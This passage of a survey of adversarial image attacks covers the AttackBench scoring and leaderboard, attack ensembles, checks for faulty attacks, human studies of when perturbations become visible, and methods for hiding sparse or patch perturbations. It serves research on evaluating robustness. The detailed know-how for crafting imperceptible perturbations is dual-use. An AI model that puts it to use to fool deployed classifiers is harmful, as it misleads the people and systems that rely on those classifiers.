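Here ρ₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images. (The published formula has ρ(ε₀) instead of ρ₀, apparently a misprint, and Scionis and colleagues write ρ(0).) The best result combines all the attacks by taking the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image, and ε₀ is the budget at which this combined curve reaches zero. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area of ρ₀ε₀ and scores 0%, while one that matches the best result on every image scores 100%.

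Suppose a network classifies three images correctly, and two attacks find these ℓ∞ perturbations, in brightness levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Median | Success at ε = 4 | Area up to 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 67% | 4.33 | 40% |
| Attack B | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 33% | 3.67 | 80% |
| Best of both | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 67% | 3.33 | 100% |

The combined curve reaches zero at 5, so ε₀ is 5. Attack A's area is (4 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4.33, and its score is (5 − 4.33)/(5 − 3.33) = 40%. Attack A does better than B and as well as the two combined on both the median and success at ε = 4. Its score is only half of B's because it needs a change four times as large as B's on the first image.

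However, the score counts attack A's perturbation of 12 as 5, so A would still score 40% if it had failed on the third image altogether.

### How *AttackBench* enforces the limit

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. On CIFAR-10, they ran all 102 against one undefended network and four defended ones, using all 10,000 test images. On ImageNet, they ran 35 of the implementations against one undefended network and three adversarially trained ones, using 5,000 images. The paper and the AttackBench website both give a total of 815 comparisons, although 102 implementations on five networks and 35 on four make only 650.

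Each attack could use up to 2,000 passes per image and generally ran with its default settings. For fixed-budget attacks, the passes used to double and bisect ε counted toward this limit.

The benchmark wraps each network in code that counts the passes. Cinà and colleagues explain that after the last permitted pass, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code finishes normally but can't improve its result. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found so far, because some implementations return their last one even if an earlier one had a smaller perturbation. Someone who runs the same code without the wrapper may therefore get worse results than the benchmark's scores.

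### The leading attacks

The table gives the three highest average scores (in percent) for each norm, from the version published in April 2025. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the weight on misclassification while it optimises the perturbation. Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
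| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted APGD 94.8 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, targeted APGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1, basic iterative method 97.3 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5, basic iterative method 94.6 | targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

These scores depend on which attacks the benchmark included. A new attack that finds smaller perturbations lowers the other attacks' scores, which the leaderboard is designed to recalculate. The ℓ0 comparison included only six implementations, against 42 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, so σ-zero's score of 98.4 is partly due to weak competition. Several of the benchmark's creators also helped to create σ-zero, DDN or FMN.

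APGD does remarkably well for an attack built for a fixed budget. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 it ties with DDN, which searches for the smallest perturbation directly, but the scores for individual networks are less even:

| CIFAR-10 network | DDN | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 81.1 |
| Adversarial training meant to cover unseen attacks | 97.9 | 96.6 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 83.2 | 92.8 |
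| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 96.6 | 96.0 |

DDN leads on four of the five networks. Excluding the network with obscured gradients, DDN averages 95.3 and APGD averages 92.9.

Attacks that use the same number of passes can take different amounts of time. Among ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code used fewer passes than PDPGD but took about three times as long. VFGA was the fastest of the leading ℓ0 attacks because it stops as soon as it succeeds, but on ImageNet it found adversarial examples for only 63.6% of the images.

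### What the leaders have in common

Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, so its length doesn't determine the size of the step. The attacks that rank first also change their step size during the run, usually from large to small. Few of the top attacks use momentum or the Adam optimiser.

*AttackBench* compares complete attacks, so its results don't isolate how much each of these features contributes. Shrinking steps may matter less than normalised gradients, since the basic iterative method keeps its step size fixed within a run but scored 98.0 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, one point more than untargeted APGD.

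### One attack, several implementations

The choice of software library can matter more than the choice of attack. ART's version of APGD scored about 65 points below the original code in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, which Cinà and colleagues attribute to its five restarts. But the gap was only about 20 points in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so ART's ℓ1 code may have another weakness.

On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2 in ℓ2 and 39.1 in ℓ∞, while the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9 and 97.0. The original used cross-entropy as its loss, and AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap of almost 60 points, because the two versions differed by only about two points in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and in Croce and Hein's tests on 43 networks, switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy by only 5.5 points. Settling the question would require changing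 only the loss within one implementation.

Some implementations of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack use two backward passes where one would be enough, because they compute the gradients of two logits separately. The TorchAttacks version of DeepFool can crash on a batch of images because of a label-handling bug, and a bug in Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can make it crash during projection.

### Assembling 568 new attacks

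Even correctly implemented attacks don't keep the same ranking everywhere. In 2023, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, divided known attacks into interchangeable parts:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | 4 |
| Saliency map, which weights the features | 3 |
| Norm used for the steps | 3 |
| Optimiser | 4 |
| Random starting point | on or off |
| Change of variables to keep values valid | on or off |

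These parts combine into 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, eight of which were already known. Sheatsley and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 iterations on seven datasets: three of images, two of network traffic, one of malware and one of phishing websites. They didn't cap computation. In some tests they instead added running time, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 2, to the size of the perturbation.

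They compared each attack's curve with the lowest accuracy that any single attack reached at each budget. This standard is easier to meet than *AttackBench*'s, which can use a different attack for every image. In the three-image example, attacks A and B each leave one image correctly classified at ε = 5, so the lowest accuracy from a single attack is 33%. Together, the two attacks break all three images, so the accuracy under *AttackBench*'s standard is 0%.

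No attack was best at every budget. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget and computing time ignored, the ten best attacks on a standard network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained network. Rankings also changed between norms, especially between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. In ℓ∞, rankings carried over almost perfectly from handwritten digits to pictures of clothing, and from one network-traffic dataset to the other. CIFAR-10 rankings did not carry over to any other dataset.

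A component's advantage can also depend on how the network was trained. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, cross-entropy beat the DLR loss in 96% of comparisons, 45 percentage points more often than on standard networks. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy works well there because the training used it too. Croce and Hein found that the DLR loss did better on average, but many of their 43 networks used other kinds of defence. The change of variables had a more consistent effect, making attacks worse in all 86 statistically significant comparisons that involved it.

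The study also shows that ranking attacks by a single accuracy threshold can be misleading. On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked attacks by the budget they needed to push accuracy below 1%. DeepFool and FAB removed most of the network's accuracy with tiny perturbations but never pushed it below 1%, so they ranked 136th and 137th of the 192 ℓ2 attacks.

### Sharing the passes among several attacks

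No attack in *AttackBench* scored 100%, so for each attack, another attack found a smaller perturbation on some images. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that divide a fixed number of passes among several minimum-norm attacks. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds passes, in multiples of 100, wherever they raise the average score most per pass. A single run can receive at most 1,000 passes, but the ensemble can include random restarts and runs aimed at particular classes.

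The resulting shares are very uneven, and giving every attack the same number of passes would waste many of them. In ℓ0, σ-zero and its restarts receive 3,200 of the first 4,000 passes. In ℓ1, two versions of APGD receive 1,000 passes each for their first runs, while FMN's first run receives only 100. Like FMN, these versions of APGD adjust ε during a single run, so they don't have to be repeated at different budgets.

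Scionis and colleagues chose the shares using 17 networks and tested the ensembles on 13 others. At the standard ℓ2 budgets, the 4,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13. AutoAttack used between 5,872 and 7,006 passes per image on seven of them. It used fewer passes than the ensemble on the other six, because it stops working on an image once an attack succeeds.

The ensembles did less well in ℓ∞. Even with 12,000 passes, they matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget on only five of the 13 networks and were 0.2 points behind on average. But like other minimum-norm attacks, they give the whole accuracy curve without extra computation.

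### Signs that an attack is failing

A success rate below 100% with an unlimited budget suggests a faulty implementation or unsuitable settings, as with Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD succeeded on 5.2% of images in ℓ2, about the share that the network misclassifies without an attack. It had used one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never began to search. The same fault had appeared in ℓ∞, but when Cinà and colleagues processed images one at a time in that norm, the TorchAttacks code succeeded on every image and did about as well as the original.

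Despite this failure, the TorchAttacks version has a published ℓ2 optimality score of 66.2. An attack that breaks no correctly classified image should score zero. The benchmark apparently doesn't score every failure as its formula requires, so a score is hard to trust without the success rate beside it.

An attack can also perform poorly despite a 100% success rate. On the network with obscured gradients, Foolbox's ℓ2 version of DeepFool succeeded on every image but scored only 0.9 because its perturbations were far larger than necessary. Comparing their sizes with those from a second attack would reveal the problem.

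Another check is to run the attack for longer. If robust accuracy keeps falling as the number of passes grows, the original run was too short. Scionis and colleagues found that increasing the passes from 4,000 to 12,000 raised their ensembles' average score by 0.28 points in ℓ∞ and 1.12 points in ℓ1, so the shorter runs had already achieved most of what the longer ones did.

These checks can miss gradient masking when a defence makes every gradient-based attack fail in the same way. *AttackBench* and the ensembles include no gradient-free attacks, so an attack could score close to 100% on such a network even if every attack tested misses much smaller perturbations. Running the gradient-free Square Attack on the same images can reveal the masking.

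## When a perturbation becomes visible

Attacks use a norm limit as a stand-in for how different an image looks, but this can fail in both directions. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows two 32×32 photographs that each look almost the same as the original after a slight shift and rotation, even though nearly all of the 3,072 values change, the ℓ2 distance is at least 15.8 and the largest change is at least 0.87. An attack with the usual CIFAR-10 budgets could not produce these images. Other images stay within a norm limit but look plainly altered, or even show something else.

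### Why equal norms look different

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured when people first notice a change to an image, and reported the results in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* Participants saw a 299 by 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until the image looked just noticeably different. They could also return to the original. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. The table gives the median change at which they stopped, in brightness levels per altered value.

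| Photograph | What changes | Values changed | Noticed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | red in 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | red in 288 pixels around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | red in 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | all three colours in 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | all three colours in a 101×101 square | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | all three colours in the whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 |

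In the first two rows, equally strong changes have the same size in every norm, because they alter the same number of values by the same amount. People still noticed the change around the eyes much sooner, so no norm can predict both results. In the last two rows, the larger perturbation was harder to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white panda.

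A single bright pixel can be less visible than faint noise. Many participants never noticed a change to one red value, even at 128 levels. Yet they noticed FGSM's noise on the panda when it had changed each value by an average of only about four levels. By the ℓ∞ norm, the noise was about 32 times smaller. (In a 32×32 image enlarged on a screen, one altered pixel would be much easier to spot.)

Noise also shows more in a clear sky than in grass, because texture hides it. Structural similarity (SSIM), an older measure of image quality, takes this into account. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows, and identical images score 1. For noise unrelated to the image, the part of the score for contrast and pattern is roughly

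(2σ² + C) / (2σ² + s² + C),

where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values in the window, s is that of the noise, and C is a small constant, usually 0.0009. Suppose the noise moves every value up or down by 8/255. In a perfectly flat window the score is 0.48, and in a textured one with σ = 0.2 it is 0.99. An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm treats the two changes as equal.

### At what budget people notice

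The standard budget of 8/255 is visible in some larger photographs. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people 50 bird images each at 224×224, made up of ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw examples of perturbed images, then judged the 50 images one at a time. They did poorly on the smallest perturbations but spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. However, four fifths of the images were perturbed, so anyone inclined to answer "perturbed" would have scored well.

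These thresholds matter most for robust networks. At 1/255, a change people usually miss, the accuracy of an undefended bird classifier fell from 73.7% to 0.15%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that held up best at 8/255 was 53.2% accurate on unaltered images and 35.3% accurate at 2/255. It therefore kept about two thirds of its correct classifications at 2/255, and an attacker would need changes that most people can detect to make it misclassify those images.

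The pattern of the perturbation matters as well as its size. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. It reports that 26 volunteers saw each perturbed face beside its original, and that at 4/255 they did no better than chance.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested attacks on models that process both images and text. Even when people knew to look for perturbations, they flagged only 42% of the adversarial images at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

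A second test in the same paper compared four attacks at 16/255. Ten participants flagged 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. The figures can be used to rank the attacks but not as detection rates, because all 40 images were perturbed and participants had to pick exactly 20, which fixed the average at 50%.

*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, has participants rate 106 images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". Unlike forced yes-or-no answers, these ratings also record how sure participants are.

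### Small changes that sway people

A perturbation can influence people without changing what they think the image shows. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks together, after adding a layer to each that blurs the image as the eye does. They showed 38 people the resulting images for 63 to 71 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The budget was 32/255, large enough to see but too small to change the label for someone with time to look. As a control, they flipped the same perturbation upside down, so that it kept its size but no longer lined up with the image.

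Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report on an experiment with this design, also with 38 people. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one. Part of the effect may come from the perturbation hiding useful details. In a version of the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, people still made more errors, 13.5% against 8.9%.

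Three further experiments removed the time limit and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two differently perturbed versions of the same picture and had to choose which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the picture showed something else.

| Comparison | People | Bias towards the networks' choice |
|---|---|---|
| More like the true class, or less like it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
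| Towards a wrong class, or the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Towards one wrong class, or towards another | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The bias grew with the perturbation budget, but it was small and appeared only because the two pictures gave people almost no other information to use. The experiments are good evidence that people can detect some of the same signal as the networks, but they provide no evidence that an 8/255 perturbation would make someone mistake a truck for a cat.

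*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* casts doubt on a related line of research, in which people guess the label a network gave to an adversarial image. People's agreement with the network was weak and depended on the images and the answer choices. Controlling for those factors reduced it to near chance. That work also used different kinds of images from the paired comparisons, so it doesn't refute them.

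### Changes that alter the true label

Limiting the norm of a perturbation can't guarantee that the altered image keeps its true label. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images in three studies, each using a different norm. Participants saw either unaltered images, ordinary adversarial examples, or images at a similar distance from the originals that were designed to mislead people as well as the network.

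| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last three columns show how often people gave the original label. For the ℓ0 study, a team member edited 75 digits by hand, changing about 35 pixels in each. Participants who gave these digits a different label were confident in their answers, so it is reasonable to say that the true label had changed.

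The CIFAR-10 results are less informative about today's budgets, which are much smaller. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual 0.5, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people.

In a small study for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had perturbed within the 8/255 budget to fool their best network. They found that some of the images no longer fitted their original labels, and they estimate that human accuracy under this attack would level off near 90%. If so, the best network on RobustBench, at 73.71%, is about 16 points below a realistic ceiling instead of 26 points below a perfect score.

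A perturbation that changes an image's true label can also hide a classifier's errors. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the true label but not the network's answer. A standard test would count that answer as robust, although it is now wrong. They found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make this failure more common. These defences train a network to ignore every change within the budget, including those that alter the true label, so a larger training budget isn't always safer.

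### Perceptual distances and their weaknesses

SSIM handles texture better than a norm does but is inaccurate in other ways. Sharif and colleagues found that photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, while one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.77. A slightly rotated photograph of a horse scored 0.36 against the original. In Sen and colleagues' data, the SSIM scores of just-noticeable changes clearly differed depending on the pattern of the change. The ℓ3 norm, which gives large changes more weight than ℓ2 does but less than ℓ∞, came closest to a constant threshold, but it still fitted the data poorly.

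Some common measures add little information beyond the norms. Curl and colleagues measured how attack success on medical images correlated with SSIM, ℓ2 size and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). On vision transformers, none of the three had a linear correlation with success stronger than 0.05. PSNR and ℓ2 ranked the perturbations in exactly opposite order. This always happens when the images are the same size, because PSNR depends only on the ℓ2 distance and the number of values.

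Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a neural network and measures the distance between their internal features. According to *R-LPIPS* (2023), researchers evaluate such measures on a large collection of human judgments about which images look alike. An attack can use LPIPS instead of a norm to limit the perturbation, but each check then requires a forward pass through the network, and using the LPIPS gradient to guide the search also requires a backward pass.

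LPIPS is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, like the neural networks it relies on. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with cases where similarity measures matched people's judgments of which of two images is closer to a third. Imperceptible perturbations often reversed the measures' ranking, while people's judgments stayed the same.

*E-LPIPS* (2019) shows that LPIPS can fail in both directions:

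- Starting from a source image, an attack moved as close as possible to an unrelated picture while keeping the LPIPS distance no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The result looked very different from the source.
- Another attack made a change that was small both to the eye and in ℓ2, yet produced a very large LPIPS distance.

The paper's own measure compares the images under many random transformations. This makes it harder to fool, at the price of more computation.

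Sen and colleagues saw a similar distortion without deliberately attacking the measure. They measured just-noticeable changes to the macaw by their distance in the features of the network that PGD had attacked. The median distance was 13.6 for PGD's perturbation and 1.8 for scattered red dots, although people found both equally hard to see. A feature distance can therefore make adversarial noise seem more visible than it is.

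People can also measure similarity themselves. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an attack that uses human judgments to guide its search. The attack needs only a few rounds, but each round takes someone's time, so it would be impractical for thousands of test images.

### Capping each change under an ℓ1 budget

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but lets an attack concentrate it on a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much attacks depend on this concentration. They fixed the total budget at 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 20 on ImageNet, then capped the change to any single colour value at levels from 64/255 down to 2/255. They tested three attacks on six standard networks, giving 18 settings. The attacks were the ℓ1 versions of APGD and FMN, and SLIDE, a gradient attack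 that changes only the values with the largest gradients at each step.

After every step, the attack projects the perturbation v onto the budget, the cap and the valid pixel range together:

zᵢ = clip(sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0)).

The clip function enforces the cap and the pixel range. If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, the projection uses λ = 0. Otherwise, it uses bisection to find the λ that makes the total equal the budget. This takes no extra passes through the network.

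Suppose the total budget is 0.5, the cap is 0.2, every pixel starts at mid-grey, and a step proposes changes of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05:

| Method | Resulting changes | Total used |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| No cap, clipped afterwards | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| Cap inside the projection | 0.2, 0.2, 0.075, 0.025 | 0.5 |

Clipping afterwards throws away more than half of the budget, while the joint projection moves it to other values.

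For each setting, Shirian and colleagues looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. It was 32/255 or lower in all 18. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median largest change fell by 80%. The effective number of changed values, which is the square of the ℓ1 norm divided by the square of the ℓ2 norm, nearly tripled. The 97% is partly a result of the selection rule, which admits nothing below 95%. What is surprising is how low the caps could go, as the results for APGD show:

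| Network | Tightest cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 96.04% | 92.65% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8/255 | 96.91% | 93.02% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 97.48% | 93.88% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2/255 | 97.38% | 98.26% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 89.03% | 84.99% | 97% |
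| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 63.50% | 67.25% | 96% |

The cap raised success in two rows. It permits no new perturbations, so the uncapped attack, which had 100 steps and one start, must have missed adversarial examples. On the ViT-B/16, a looser cap of 32/255 reached 78.75% success, so the 4/255 cap achieved only 85% of the best result found. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, a 64/255 cap beat no cap by 4.0 points when APGD made one run, but by only 2.0 points when it made five.

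Enforcing the cap during the search worked much better than clipping the perturbation afterwards. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, FMN succeeded on 91.9% of images with the cap in the projection and on 3.8% with clipping. For APGD the figures were 92.2% and 46.7%. Clipping probably lowers FMN's success rate more because its perturbations only just cross the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of one restores the correct label.

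Adversarially trained networks varied more. A cap of 32/255 was enough for APGD on a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 attacks, but one trained against attacks in three norms needed 64/255. On two transformers trained against ℓ∞ attacks, APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. Such networks are trained to resist small changes across the whole image, which may force an attack to make a few large ones. But SLIDE kept all of its success on the ImageNet transformer at 4/255, so that can't be the full explanation.

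On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the 4/255 cap reduced APGD's median LPIPS distance by 68% and its success rate by about four percentage points. Shirian and colleagues did not test whether people see the difference, and the changes may already have been hard to see without the cap. A budget of 20 allows a total change of 5,100 brightness levels, and Sen and colleagues' participants noticed scattered dots on the panda only at a total of 8,928.

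### Hiding sparse changes

Sparse attacks make large changes, which need to be placed where they won't stand out. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein limit how much each pixel can change based on the variation around it. They measure the variation between horizontal neighbours and between vertical neighbours, and base the limit on the smaller of the two. In a flat area both are zero, so the pixel can't change. On a straight vertical edge the values vary from left to right but not from top to bottom, so the limit is zero there too.

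The contrast limits weaken the attack. They rule out many perturbations and permit no new ones, so even a perfect search must change at least as many pixels as it would without them, and some images may have no adversarial example left.

GreedyFool chooses pixels where changes are harder to see. Dong and colleagues trained a separate network to produce a distortion map, an estimate of how visible a change would be at each pixel. The attack selects pixels using both the map and the gradient, so it may skip an effective pixel in a smooth area for a less effective one in a textured area. As a result, it may need to change more pixels. Training the network also takes computation, but only once, before the attacks begin.

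Attacks can also hide changes by exploiting colour perception, because equal steps in red, green and blue (RGB) values don't look equally large. Zhao, Liu and Larson, in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (2020), replaced the ℓ2 term in Carlini and Wagner's attack with a formula for perceived colour difference. The attack remained effective, but its perturbations were larger in RGB values, so they may exceed a norm budget that the original attack would meet. This version keeps the slow search for a penalty weight, which a second version avoids by alternating between steps that mislead the classifier and steps that reduce the colour difference.

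Careful placement can even hide a patch, a perturbation confined to one region of the image. *IAP* (2025) chooses the patch's location and contents to make it less visible. In its test, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared adversarial images with clean ones side by side. They identified the adversarial image in 4.2% of pairs for IAP and 94.5% for MPGD, the baseline attack.
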